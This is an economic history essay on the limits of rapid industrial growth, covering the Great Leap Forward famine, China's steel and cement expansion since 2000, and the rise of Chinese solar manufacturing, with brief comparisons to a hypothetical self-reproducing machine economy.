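The campaign began by moving workers off farms. An and colleagues report that the agricultural workforce fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. Lin and Yang, in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, cite a fall of 41 million, or 21 percent. About 17 million of these workers went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and nearly 16 million moved to cities. MacroPolo (2018), a research group that studied China's economy, estimates that about 100 million people were mobilized to make steel. An and colleagues give roughly that number for irrigation, land reclamation and furnaces combined, so the steel campaign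 alone probably involved fewer.

Those who left farm work were usually the strongest workers, and in some places grain rotted in the fields. A former commune official in Henan province remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest."

The government did not notice the damage, because local officials were competing to report enormous yields. The table compares the figures the government announced with an outside estimate from *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) and with the official figures China released decades later.

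| Year | Grain output announced at the time | Outside estimate, 1962 | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 185 | 185 | 195 |
| 1958 | 375, then cut to 250 | 210 | 200 |
| 1959 | 270 | 192 | 170 |
| 1960 | – | 185 | 144 |
| 1961 | – | 185 | 148 |
| 1962 | – | – | 160 |

*Million metric tons.*

Foreign experts did not believe the claims for 1958, but they underestimated the depth of the collapse. Their estimate for 1960 was 28 percent above the later official figure. An and colleagues suspect that even the later official figure for 1958 is closer to a guess than a measurement.

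False reports did their worst damage through procurement, in which the state took grain from farmers to feed cities and to export. In Guangshan county, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tons and set a levy of 75,500 tons, a little under a third. The real harvest was 88,392 tons, so the levy was 85 percent of it. Officials collected 62,500 tons and then began a brutal search for grain they thought peasants were hiding.

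Nationally, grain procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, although the harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959. The government believed it had a surplus and encouraged farmers to plant less grain, and the area sown fell by 13 percent in two years. Net grain exports reached almost 4 million tons in 1959, nearly double their earlier average. The grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 193 in 1959 and 182 in 1960.

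China's investment rose from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959. This was close to Singapore's peak of 47 percent, although about four-fifths of China's people still worked in agriculture. Much of the money went into projects that competed for the same materials. Local governments, which had just gained control of many enterprises, started so many construction projects that they spread the limited supply of iron too thinly. Large steelworks depended on railways, which themselves needed steel. Small local works were meant to avoid this dependence, but by the end of 1958 planners were calling for better transport to supply them and to carry their pig iron to larger plants.

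The government moderated some policies early in 1959. That summer the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, openly criticized the campaign, and Mao removed him and revived it. In August officials admitted that they had inflated the 1958 figures. Within about two months they announced that China had already exceeded its 1959 targets, as Time's *Red China the Numbers Game* reported.

The government retreated only in 1960. It cut procurement and sent tens of millions of people back to the countryside, and in 1961 it began importing grain. The harvest did not pass its 1957 level again until 1966.

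### Why the harvest collapsed

An, Li and Yang built a model in which the government tries to maximize industrial output but must feed industrial workers with grain from the farms. A simplified version shows why a false belief about farming was dangerous. Suppose each farm worker grows 1.25 units of food and everyone eats one unit. Four-fifths of the workforce must then farm. The planners believe that collective farming has raised output per farm worker by 40 percent, to 1.75 units, so they leave only 57 percent of workers on the land. In fact, output per farm worker has fallen by 5 percent, to about 1.19 units. The harvest now provides only 68 percent of the food people need.

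The full model adds a delay, because grain left in the villages after one harvest feeds the people who grow the next. Excessive procurement therefore weakens the following year's workers, and output can keep falling for a year after the planners learn the truth and send people back to the farms.

To test this, they estimated how grain output in 25 provinces between 1954 and 1977 depended on labor, land, machinery, fertilizer, weather and several policies. They also included the grain left in the villages, as a measure of how well farm workers ate. Their 2001 results divide the fall in output as follows.

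| Cause | Share of the fall in grain output |
|---|---|
| Excessive procurement, through weaker workers | 51.7% |
| Labor and other resources moved out of farming | 28.6% |
| Communal kitchens, which wasted food | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| Greater use of machinery and fertilizer | −15.8% |

The final version, *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), attributes 61 percent of the fall to procurement and diverted resources together, compared with 80 percent in the earlier version. The estimate changed so much that the exact shares may not be reliable, but both versions attribute most of the fall to these two policies.

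The government long blamed the weather for the poor harvests. Natural disasters hit about 15 percent of the sown area in 1959–61, twice the share of the previous three years, but they also hit 13 percent in 1962 and 1963, when harvests were recovering.

Lin (1990), in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, instead attributes the crisis to the government's decision in the fall of 1958 to take away farmers' right to leave their collectives. Supervising farm work is difficult, so a collective depends on its members choosing to work hard. If they can leave, a lazy member risks driving out the hard workers and losing the benefits of the collective. Lin argues that members lost their reason to work hard once this threat was gone.

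Lin's critics replied in a 1993 journal symposium. One argued nearly the opposite, that members must lose something by leaving or they will shirk and then quit. Others questioned whether membership had ever been voluntary. The survey by An and colleagues supports the second objection, since 60 percent of the provinces in their sample already denied the right to leave in 1957. About a third, however, never made membership officially compulsory. They found that losing the right to leave played only a minor part in the collapse.

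Lin and Yang defend the argument by noting that farm productivity stayed low until China returned to family farming around 1980, long after the famine and the giant communes had ended. This is good evidence that collective farming weakened incentives, but it does less to explain why output fell so suddenly in 1959 and 1960 and then partly recovered while peasants still could not leave the collectives.

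### Why people starved

A poor harvest does not by itself explain the deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that the grain left in the countryside after procurement from the 1959 harvest came to 2,329 calories per person a day. They estimate that the rural population needed an average of 1,871 for heavy labor and healthy child development, and 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure seems very low for a shortage lasting many months, and seed, animal feed and waste would have used up some of the grain. Still, if peasants had shared the rest evenly across the country, far fewer should have died.

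Food was distributed very unevenly. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where people grew more grain per head. The same pattern appears among rural counties, where the 1990 census shows how many people born in the famine years survived. To guard against false harvest reports, Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with harvests estimated from weather and soil.

One explanation for the famine is that the state set grain quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. For example, if officials expected 400 kilograms of grain per person in one county and 250 in another, and wanted to leave 200 in each, they would set quotas of 200 and 50 kilograms per person.

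| | Productive county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota set in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest, 20 percent lower | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| Grain left | 120 kg | 150 kg |

The more productive county ends up with less food because its harvest fell by more kilograms and its quota did not change. In a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths to this mechanism. It could operate even if local officials did not lie, because the quotas could not be adjusted after a bad harvest. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent to politically radical provincial leaders, who took more grain.

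Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. Most come from demographers, who could begin this work only when China released population data in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They compare deaths in the famine years with the number they would expect in normal times. Coale estimated 16.5 million in 1981. Peng estimated 23 million from a 1982 fertility survey. Ashton and colleagues estimated 30 million from the 1964 and 1982 censuses and registered births and deaths. The highest figure is from the historian Frank Dikötter. The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unregistered and nobody knows exactly what the normal death rate would have been.

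### A physical limit or a failure of planning

China had plenty of workers in 1958, but those who left farms still needed food, so the amount each peasant could grow limited how fast the industrial workforce could expand. Honest planners would have faced the same limit, but they would probably have seen food prices rising or stocks shrinking and slowed down. Robots would need power and repairs instead of food, and a machine economy could make a similar mistake by moving too many of them from power stations and repair shops to new factories.

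Bad planning and politics caused the famine much more than physical necessity did. The state exported grain while people starved, and it also held reserves. *Great Chinese Famine*, an encyclopedia article, puts them at about 6 million tons in 1960, a quarter of what the government believed it had, while Meng and colleagues cite 30 million tons used up by the end of the famine. Even 6 million tons would have given about 60 million people an extra 1,000 calories a day for a year, though the cities also depended on this grain.

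The record does not allow such a clear division for steel. Output fell in 1961 after the harvest had failed and while the government was sending workers home, so nobody can tell how long the major plants could have kept growing if the countryside had been fed. The shortage of skilled furnace workers limited output in 1958, but training could ease it. Mao had wanted China to produce 700 million tons a year by the mid-1970s, and it passed that level several decades after his target date.

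## China's steel and cement since 2000

China's steel output rose from 129 million tons in 2000 to 637 million in 2010, and its cement output tripled over the same decade. During World War II, the United States had restarted idle furnaces and converted car factories to make tanks. China had to build new steel plants, because it had far too few idle furnaces to account for a fivefold increase and car factories can't be converted into blast furnaces.

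| Year | Steel | Cement | Year | Steel | Cement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 129 | 597 | 2013 | 822 | 2,400 |
| 2001 | 152 | 661 | 2014 | 822 | 2,500 |
| 2002 | 182 | 725 | 2015 | 804 | 2,400 |
| 2003 | 222 | 862 | 2016 | 808 | 2,400 |
| 2004 | 283 | 967 | 2017 | 871 | 2,300 |
| 2005 | 353 | 1,069 | 2018 | 929 | 2,200 |
| 2006 | 419 | 1,237 | 2019 | 995 | 2,300 |
| 2007 | 489 | 1,361 | 2020 | 1,065 | 2,400 |
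| 2008 | 503 | 1,424 | 2021 | 1,035 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 572 | 1,644 | 2022 | 1,018 | 2,100 |
| 2010 | 637 | 1,882 | 2023 | 1,029 | 2,019 |
| 2011 | 702 | 2,100 | 2024 | 1,005 | 1,825 |
| 2012 | 731 | 2,200 | 2025 | 961 | 1,690 |

*Million metric tons of crude steel and cement. Cement figures for 2011 to 2022 are rounded to the nearest 100 million.*

The figures up to 2010 come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Output of Industrial Products by Region*. Steel output for 2011 to 2020 comes from the *Steel Statistical Yearbook 2021* (2021) of worldsteel, the steel industry's international association. Xinhua's *China Yearbook 2025* (2026) gives steel and cement output for 2023 and 2024, and the bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives both for 2025.

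| Material | Fastest period since 2000 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 2004 | 27.2% | 2.9 years |
| Steel | 2001–06 | 22.6% | 3.4 years |
| Steel | 2000–10 | 17.4% | 4.3 years |
| Cement | 2003 | 18.9% | 4.0 years |
| Cement | 2002–07 | 13.4% | 5.5 years |
| Cement | 2000–10 | 12.2% | 6.0 years |

The year in which steel output grew fastest depends on the source. The Economic Policy Institute's *Crude steel production by country, 1980–2013* reproduces worldsteel's older figures, which put 2004 output 10 million tons lower. In those figures, growth peaks in 2005 at 30.4 percent, a rate that would double output in 2.6 years. The choice of source hardly affects growth rates over longer periods.

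Cement output had grown even faster in the early 1990s, from a smaller base. It rose by 17.8 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, doubling in a little over four years.

China's capital stock grew 12.9 percent a year from 2002 to 2012. The ten-year growth rates for steel and cement fall on either side of that figure, which somewhat supports the capital estimates because tonnage does not depend on a price index.

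### Where the official figures go wrong

Official figures probably understated China's steel output for years. Many small mills melted scrap in cheap induction furnaces and illegally sold the steel as reinforcing bar, and much of it was never counted. In 2017 the government closed about 140 million tons of this capacity, and the mills' customers switched to legal producers. Some of the 15 percent rise in official output between 2016 and 2018 therefore only replaced uncounted steel.

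Revisions can also be large. Worldsteel first put China's 2013 steel output at 779 million tons and later raised the estimate to 822 million. With the revised figures, growth that year was 12.4 percent instead of 8.7 percent.

China's figures for rolled steel are too high because when one mill rolls a coil and another rolls it thinner, both report the full weight. The statistics bureau recorded 803 million tons of rolled steel in 2010, but a note to its table gives an industry estimate of 617 million without the double counting. Crude steel is a better basis for forecasts because it is counted only once, before rolling.

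Even crude steel has become harder to interpret. In 2025 official crude steel output fell by 4.4 percent and pig iron by 3.0 percent, while finished steel rose by 3.1 percent, according to SteelOrbis' *China's crude steel output down 44 million mt in 2025* (2026). These figures may have diverged because mills used less scrap and re-rolled more steel. But the government has pressed mills since 2021 to limit crude steel output. This gives them a reason to under-report it, so the true decline may be smaller than the official one.

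Cement tonnage is an imperfect guide to the growth of plant. Kilns make clinker, which mills grind with gypsum and often with slag or ash, so output can rise without new kilns. The replacement of old kilns was probably more important, and it means that tonnage understates how much new plant was built. Modern rotary kilns made roughly a tenth of China's cement in 2000 and about four-fifths in 2010, as small, dirty shaft kilns closed. Cement output from modern kilns must have risen at least twentyfold while total output only tripled.

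Since 2023 the published totals have covered only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). This matters little for steelworks, but it may leave out some small cement-grinding firms and make the recent fall look slightly larger than it was.

### How China added capacity so quickly

Builders used the same cement plant design many times. The standard line made 5,000 tons of clinker a day, and a few engineering institutes designed most of the lines. Crews moved from one site to the next, and equipment makers could produce kilns and mills in series. China had imported much of this machinery in earlier decades, but by the mid-2000s domestic firms could supply nearly all of it.

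Private steelmakers expanded aggressively, often with small furnaces of a familiar design. They also bought used equipment. Shagang, a private firm near Shanghai, bought a closed steelworks in Dortmund, Germany, and sent nearly a thousand workers to take it apart. They finished in under a year, about two years sooner than the seller had expected.

Local officials wanted the tax revenue and jobs, and their careers depended partly on growth. They offered cheap land and helped firms borrow from state-owned banks at low interest rates. Some helped firms avoid central controls. When the private steelmaker Tieben planned a mill in Jiangsu province that would make 8.4 million tons of steel a year, local officials split it into 22 smaller projects that did not need Beijing's approval. The central government found out and stopped construction in 2004.

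China's own mines could not have supplied enough ore for the new furnaces. Its iron ore imports rose from 70 million tons in 2000 to 619 million in 2010, enough to make roughly two-thirds of that year's pig iron. Australian and Brazilian miners supplied most of the increase, so the steel boom depended on mines, railways and ports that other countries built.

### Build times and costs

Chinese firms built large steelworks somewhat faster than foreign firms did. Three companies began building new coastal steelworks within six months of each other. Magnitogorsk is a much older comparison.

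| Steelworks | Start of construction | First iron | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shougang, Caofeidian, China | March 2007 | May 2009 | 26 |
| Hyundai Steel, Dangjin, South Korea | October 2006 | January 2010 | 39 |
| ThyssenKrupp, near Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | September 2006 | July 2010 | 46 |
| Magnitogorsk, Soviet Union | March 1929 | January 1932 | 34 |

Caofeidian was a state showpiece with some of the world's largest furnaces. Private mills often took only about a year to add a small furnace to an existing site.

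The first phase at Caofeidian cost about 68 billion yuan, or roughly $1,000 for each ton of annual steel capacity. ThyssenKrupp's works cost about €5.2 billion, or around $1,400 a ton, even though it had no rolling mills. Tieben's budget was about $150 a ton, but the plant was never finished, so this is only what its private owner hoped to spend. Cheap land and weak pollution controls would have accounted for some of the saving.

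The gap was wider for cement. A standard Chinese line took 12 to 18 months to build and cost around $50 per ton of annual capacity. Holcim's plant at Ste. Genevieve, Missouri, which opened in 2009, took years to permit and then about three years to build, and it cost at least $250 per ton.

### What held growth back

The first widespread shortage was of electricity, which most provinces rationed in 2004. Generation grew by about 15 percent in both 2003 and 2004, its fastest pace of the decade, but heavy industry grew faster. Steel output still had its best year in 2004, so the shortage slowed the mills less than it slowed many other users. China almost doubled its electricity output between 2002 and 2007, which implies a doubling time of 5.1 years, compared with Binder's estimate of about four years for a machine economy.

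Iron ore became scarce next, because opening a mine and its railway takes longer than building a furnace. The contract price of ore rose by 71.5 percent in 2005. This reduced Chinese mills' profits and probably discouraged some expansion, but they still raised output by 25 percent that year.

The central government repeatedly tried to slow the industry because it feared wasteful investment. It stopped Tieben as a warning to others, yet steel output rose another 73 percent in the three years after 2004. The controls may have prevented still faster growth, but local governments did not enforce them strictly because they had too much to gain from new mills.

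In 2008 demand clearly limited growth. The global financial crisis hit construction and exports, and growth in steel output fell to 2.8 percent. The government then launched a 4 trillion yuan stimulus, much of it for railways and other infrastructure. In 2009 steel output rose by 14 percent and cement output by 15 percent, as demand recovered and new plants opened.

Labor was not the obvious limit in any of these phases. According to Xinhua, farm employment fell from 360 million in 2000 to 163 million in 2024, while industry and construction gained about 50 million workers. Particular skills may have been scarce, and more workers could have built power stations and mines sooner. Even so, the fastest steel expansion on this scale happened in a country with a huge reserve of labor, and at its best annual growth rate, output would still have taken nearly three years to double.

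### When construction stopped growing

Cement output peaked in 2014 and steel output in 2020. No shortage of plant explains either peak. China needed less new construction.

Demand for building materials can fall sharply even if the stock of buildings doesn't shrink. Suppose a country has 40 billion square meters of floor space, wants 60 billion, and builds 2 billion a year until it gets there. If buildings last 60 years, it then needs only 1 billion a year for replacement, so cement use halves even though cement plants can still produce as much as before and incomes haven't fallen.

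China's decline has been less orderly, because developers built and borrowed too much. In 2024 the floor space of completed buildings fell by 28 percent and sales of new buildings by 13 percent, according to Xinhua. Cement output fell by 9.6 percent that year and another 6.9 percent in 2025, which left it about a third below its peak. Cement is heavy, cheap and hard to store, so its makers cannot easily sell a surplus abroad.

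Steelmakers also sell to manufacturers and foreign buyers. China's output of motor vehicles rose by 9.8 percent in 2025 and its output of power generation equipment by 37.6 percent, and Reuters' *China Steel Output Hit 7-Year Low on Property Market Slump* (2026) reports record steel exports. These sales did not make up for the fall in demand from construction. Caixin's *China's Crude Steel Output Falls For Second Straight Year* (2026) likewise links the fall in steel output below a billion tons to the shift away from property-driven growth.

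Both industries now have too much capacity. If every plant in use at the peak still stood, at least a tenth of steel capacity and a third of cement capacity would have been idle in 2025. Some old plants have closed, but others were already idle at the peak. The surplus began building long before output fell. According to the Economic Policy Institute, unused steel capacity worldwide rose from 203 million tons in 2006 to 517 million in 2013, while China supplied nearly all the growth in output.

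The figures for 2026 suggest a slower decline, with no return to rapid growth. S&P Global's *Global steel output edges up as African surge offsets Mideast drop* (2026) attributes a 0.7 percent fall in world steel output in the first half of the year to China. In September China produced 73.6 million tons of crude steel, 0.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to industry association figures in 李's *中钢协：9月全国生产粗钢7359万吨，同比增长0.1%* (2026). Exports no longer provided growth, falling by 2.3 percent to 95.5 million tons in the first ten months, according to figures from the same association in 东方财富网's *中钢协：10月我国出口钢材985.4万吨 环比下降6.1%* (2026).

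China's cement output rose by 6.8 percent in January and February 2026, according to *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). The rise is weak evidence of a recovery, because the country makes only about a tenth of its annual cement in those two winter months.

A machine economy that reinvested its output would keep building factories, so its demand for materials need not level off as China's did. China's growth rates after about 2013 are therefore weak evidence of how fast such an economy could expand. The years from 2000 to 2007 are better evidence, because customers then wanted nearly everything the mills could make.

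### Comparison with American war production

American steel output rose by only 8 percent between 1941 and 1944, to about 82 million metric tons. China started from a larger base in 2000 and added 131 million tons of annual output in 2004 and 2005 alone. Its rapid growth lasted more than a decade, far longer than a country can keep raising output by adding shifts or converting factories.

Better use of existing plants cannot explain much of the increase. Even if Chinese mills used 70 percent of their capacity in 2000 and 90 percent in 2010, capacity would still have grown almost fourfold, doubling about every five years. This is much better evidence of how fast a country can build heavy industry than the yearly doubling of American aircraft output.

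But steel and cement are only two materials, and their makers drew workers, power and machinery from the rest of the economy. Other products in the statistics bureau's table grew at very different rates.

| Chinese output, 2000–10 | Total growth | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 8.8-fold | 24.3% | 3.2 years |
| Crude steel | 5.0-fold | 17.4% | 4.3 years |
| Metal-cutting machine tools | 3.9-fold | 14.7% | 5.0 years |
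| Cement | 3.2-fold | 12.2% | 6.0 years |
| Electricity | 3.1-fold | 12.0% | 6.1 years |

Car production grew fastest, from a small base. Machine tools are closer to what a self-reproducing economy would need, but the table probably understates their growth, because it counts a simple lathe and a computer-controlled one as one tool each. Electricity, which every other industry on the list uses, took the longest to double.

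## Solar manufacturing in China

Chinese factories made 1.07 gigawatts (GW) of solar cells in 2007 and about 695 GW in 2024, roughly 650 times as much. China's steel output, by comparison, rose fivefold in its fastest decade. But solar manufacturing started as a tiny industry that could draw on a much larger economy.

Making a solar panel takes four steps:

1. Chemical plants refine silicon into polysilicon that is more than 99.999 percent pure, which uses a great deal of energy.
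2. Furnaces melt the polysilicon and form it into ingots, and saws slice these into thin wafers.
3. Cell factories treat the wafers so that sunlight drives a current through them, then add metal contacts.
4. Module factories solder the cells together and seal them behind glass. The finished module is what most people call a solar panel.

The industry measures polysilicon in tons and the products made from it in gigawatts, the power they could deliver in full sun. A Chinese panel's average output over a year, including nights and cloudy weather, is about a sixth of that.

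### Capacity, output and installations

People often confuse solar manufacturing capacity, production and installations. In 2025 the world's factories could have made more than 1,400 GW of modules, according to Kaizuka (2026), an analyst at the consultancy RTS. They made about 810 GW, and customers installed 698 GW. *China's Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand* (Ng) reports a lower estimate of world output, 694 GW, from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA).

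| Year | Polysilicon made | Wafers made | Cells made | Modules made | Panels installed in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.23 | – | – | – | 0.01 |
| 2007 | – | – | 1.07 | – | 0.02 |
| 2010 | – | – | 11 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 84 | – | – | 21 | 2.7 |
| 2014 | 136 | 38 | 33 | 36 | 10.6 |
| 2015 | 165 | 48 | 41 | 44 | 15.2 |
| 2021 | 506 | 227 | 198 | 182 | 54.9 |
| 2022 | 857 | 371 | 331 | 295 | 87.4 |
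| 2024 | 1,836 | 773 | 695 | 627 | 278 |
| 2025 | 1,340 | 680 | 660 | 575 | 317 |

*Chinese output and installations. Polysilicon in thousand tons, everything else in GW. Output for 2014, 2021 and 2024 follows from published growth rates.*

The earliest output figures come from AltEnergyMag (2007), World of Renewables' *Production rose from just 3 MW in 2001 to 1070 MW*, Roney (2011) and the *China National Photovoltaics Status Report 2012* (2012) by IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar power program. The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from Lv, Xu and Wang's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2015* (2016), and those for 2021 and 2022 come from IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2022* (2023). The latest figures come from IEA PVPS's *China 2025 Country Update* and GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW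 in 2025*.

The 2025 figures may still change. CPIA first put that year's module output at 620 GW and later at 575 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. The figure for installations also depends on how capacity is measured. The official 317 GW measures the alternating-current power that solar farms can send to the grid. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) gives about 415 GW, probably because it uses the panels' rated capacity, which is higher.

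Factory capacity is harder to determine. Estimates of China's capacity in 2007 differed sevenfold. Later figures are better but do not cover every manufacturing step in every year.

| End of year | Polysilicon, thousand tons | Wafers, GW | Cells, GW | Modules, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 64 | 53 | 71 |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 650 | 506 | 552 |
| 2024 | 3,200 | – | – | 1,157 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 1,089 |

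The 2024 polysilicon figure comes from Caixin Global's *The Peril of Excess Solar Power Capacity* (2025). VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026) assumes that global capacity at the end of 2025 was at least 1,230 GW for wafers, 1,260 GW for cells and 1,460 GW for modules.

### How the doubling time changed

| Chinese output | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2001–07 | 166% | 0.7 years |
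| Cells | 2007–10 | 117% | 0.9 years |
| Cells | 2010–15 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Cells | 2015–21 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Cells | 2021–24 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| Polysilicon | 2006–11 | 225% | 0.6 years |
| Polysilicon | 2011–15 | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Polysilicon | 2015–21 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Polysilicon | 2021–24 | 54% | 1.6 years |

The first rows show another case of fast growth from almost nothing, since China made only 3 megawatts of cells in 2001. The last rows are more surprising because growth sped up again after 2021, when the industry was already nearly 200 times as large as in 2007. Projections of solar growth based on past rates therefore vary widely with the years chosen.

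The slow middle period had more to do with weak sales than with difficulty building factories. The typical price of a module fell from 13 yuan per watt in 2010 to 4.5 yuan in 2012. More than half of China's small and medium-sized module makers had stopped production by late 2011, according to a survey that IEA PVPS cites. Chinese installations also fell from 52.9 GW in 2017 to 30.1 GW in 2019, after the government cut subsidies for new solar farms.

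The stock of working panels is the closest solar equivalent of a capital stock. It grew from 43 GW at the end of 2015 to about 1,200 GW at the end of 2025, doubling about every two years. China's total capital stock took almost six years to double in its fastest decade.

The solar industry could grow this fast partly because it stayed small relative to China's economy. In 2022 it employed about 2.8 million people, well under 1 percent of China's workers, and its sales of 1.4 trillion yuan equaled a little over 1 percent of GDP.

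### What made the growth possible

Cell and module factories were easy to copy because most of the know-how came with the machines. A firm could buy a complete production line and run it with little experience. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) reports that in 2009, 15 suppliers sold complete cell lines and 26 sold complete module lines, but only one sold a complete line for making ingots. This helps explain why Chinese firms began with cells and modules and moved into wafers and polysilicon later.

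People also brought knowledge from abroad and carried it between firms. The founder of Suntech, then China's largest solar firm, had studied and worked in Australia, and 61 percent of the board members of the three largest firms had studied or worked abroad. Employees left to join competitors or start their own companies so often that the nine biggest firms agreed not to hire one another's skilled staff. Equipment makers also spread knowledge, because they could sell one customer's improvements to others.

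Solar factories became much cheaper. In 2007 a plant that could make 100 megawatts of cells a year cost about $125 million, or $1.25 billion per gigawatt. By 2011 Chinese firms were making many of the furnaces and other machines themselves. In 2026 TCL Solar budgeted 2.6 billion yuan, less than $20 million per gigawatt of cells, to convert 20 GW of cell lines and 25 GW of module lines to a newer design by early 2027. Conversion costs less than building a new factory, but this cannot explain most of the gap.

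Thunder Said Energy, a consultancy, estimates that thinner wafers have cut the polysilicon in each watt of panel by two-thirds since 2005. A polysilicon plant can therefore supply three times as many watts of panels without expanding.

Governments paid for much of the demand for solar panels and some of the supply. In the 2000s Germany, Japan and Spain guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and China exported about 98 percent of the panels it made in 2008. After China announced its climate targets in 2020, local governments offered solar firms land, tax breaks and finance, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS blames these incentives for much of the later overcapacity.

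### The polysilicon shortage of 2020–2022

The four steps expanded at different speeds. A Chinese module line could start production about six months after a firm decided to build it, and a cell factory within about a year. A polysilicon plant typically took 12 to 18 months to build and several more months to reach full output, because it is a large chemical works that must keep impurities to a few parts per billion.

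When demand for panels jumped after 2020, polysilicon ran short. Caixin Global's growth figures imply that China could make about 470,000 tons a year at the end of 2020. It made 506,000 tons in 2021, but only because existing plants ran at full capacity and new ones opened during the year. Cell makers' output that year was only 55 percent of their year-end capacity.

The price of polysilicon rose from about 60,000 yuan a ton in mid-2020 to about 300,000 yuan in late 2022. Modules at the time needed about 2.3 grams of polysilicon per watt, so the cost of that polysilicon rose from 0.14 to 0.69 yuan per watt. A typical module sold for 1.9 yuan per watt in 2022, so more than a third of its price went to polysilicon makers.

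Such profits attracted investment. Almost all of the major Chinese producers planned to add 100,000 tons by 2023, according to PV Tech's *Global module capacity to boom in 2021*. A new firm, Lihao, started production in 2022, joined the world's ten largest producers in 2023 and ranked fifth in 2024, as Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* reports.

The polysilicon shortage slowed the industry's growth but did not stop it. In 2022 polysilicon output rose by 69 percent, wafer output by 64 percent and cell output by 67 percent. These rates are similar because wafer and cell makers could expand only as fast as their supply of polysilicon. Even polysilicon, the bottleneck, was growing fast enough to double in 1.3 years.

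As the new plants opened, the price of polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a ton to 65,000 during 2023, and by another 40 percent in 2024. During an earlier shortage, the price had risen from $20 a kilogram in 2002 to $400 in 2008, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Chinese Polysilicon Firms Face Potential Problems*, and a rush of construction helped end that shortage too. In both cases, investors responded to a price that was out of date by the time their plants opened.

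### Overcapacity since 2024

By the end of 2024 China could make 3.2 million tons of polysilicon a year, nearly seven times as much as four years earlier. It made 1.34 million tons in 2025. Module makers used 53 percent of their capacity that year.

In the first half of 2025, average prices were 88 percent below their peak for polysilicon, 90 percent for wafers, 81 percent for cells and 66 percent for modules, according to PV Tech's *China's PV industry mid-2025 review* (2025). Manufacturers lost about 12 billion yuan in the second quarter and 6.4 billion in the third, according to CPIA figures in TaiyangNews' *China's 9M 2025 Solar PV Exports Rise As Prices Rebound*. Polysilicon output was heading for its first annual fall since 2013, and wafer output for its first since 2009, Xiao reported in *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years* (2025).

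China's module capacity fell by only 5.8 percent, or 67 GW, in 2025. Firms are reluctant to scrap new factories, and each would benefit most if its competitors closed theirs first. In July 2025 the industry ministry met 14 solar executives, and the next month the main polysilicon producers announced plans to cut output by a third, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026*. Producers also planned a joint company to buy up excess polysilicon capacity. Seven firms control over 80 percent of polysilicon capacity, so a deal would be easier to reach among them than among the many module makers.

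The government also reduced its support. Since June 2025 it has required new solar farms to sell their electricity at market prices, and developers rushed to finish projects before the change. In April 2026 it ended the tax rebate on exported panels. Chinese installations in the first half of 2026 were 66 percent lower than a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*, although the value of solar exports rose by 24 percent. Installations began to grow again in the third quarter, and Bernreuter Research's *News on China* gives 200 GW as a possible total for the whole year.

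Electricity demand helps explain why the market could not absorb more panels. China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025, about 500 billion more than in 2024. The panels it installed that year can produce roughly 410 to 480 billion kWh annually, enough to meet most of that increase. Installing panels faster would mean displacing existing power stations that are already paid for and also work at night.

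The capacity of China's batteries and other new storage rose more than 40-fold between 2020 and 2025, doubling in under a year on average. By the end of 2025 they could hold 351 million kWh, enough to run the country for only about 18 minutes. Grid operators in some western provinces were already turning away solar power in 2022, though China as a whole used 98 percent of what its panels could produce.

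A machine economy could use the extra electricity, but it would need power lines and storage. Otherwise its factories would have to stop at night and lose the gain from running around the clock.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 1,000 kWh to make and yields 1,000 kWh a year, so its payback time is one year. A field of 100 such panels can power the production of new ones at a rate of 100 a year. The new panels immediately help power production, so the field grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year and doubles in about eight months.

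If the energy payback time is T years, a solar field's continuous growth rate cannot exceed 1/T per year, and the field cannot double in less than 0.693 × T years. This holds even if labor, materials and factories are free. If half the electricity goes to other uses, the minimum doubling time is twice as long.

The limit applies only to solar plants that power their own expansion. China's stock of panels doubled about every eight months between 2010 and 2013, but the factories that made them ran mostly on coal power.

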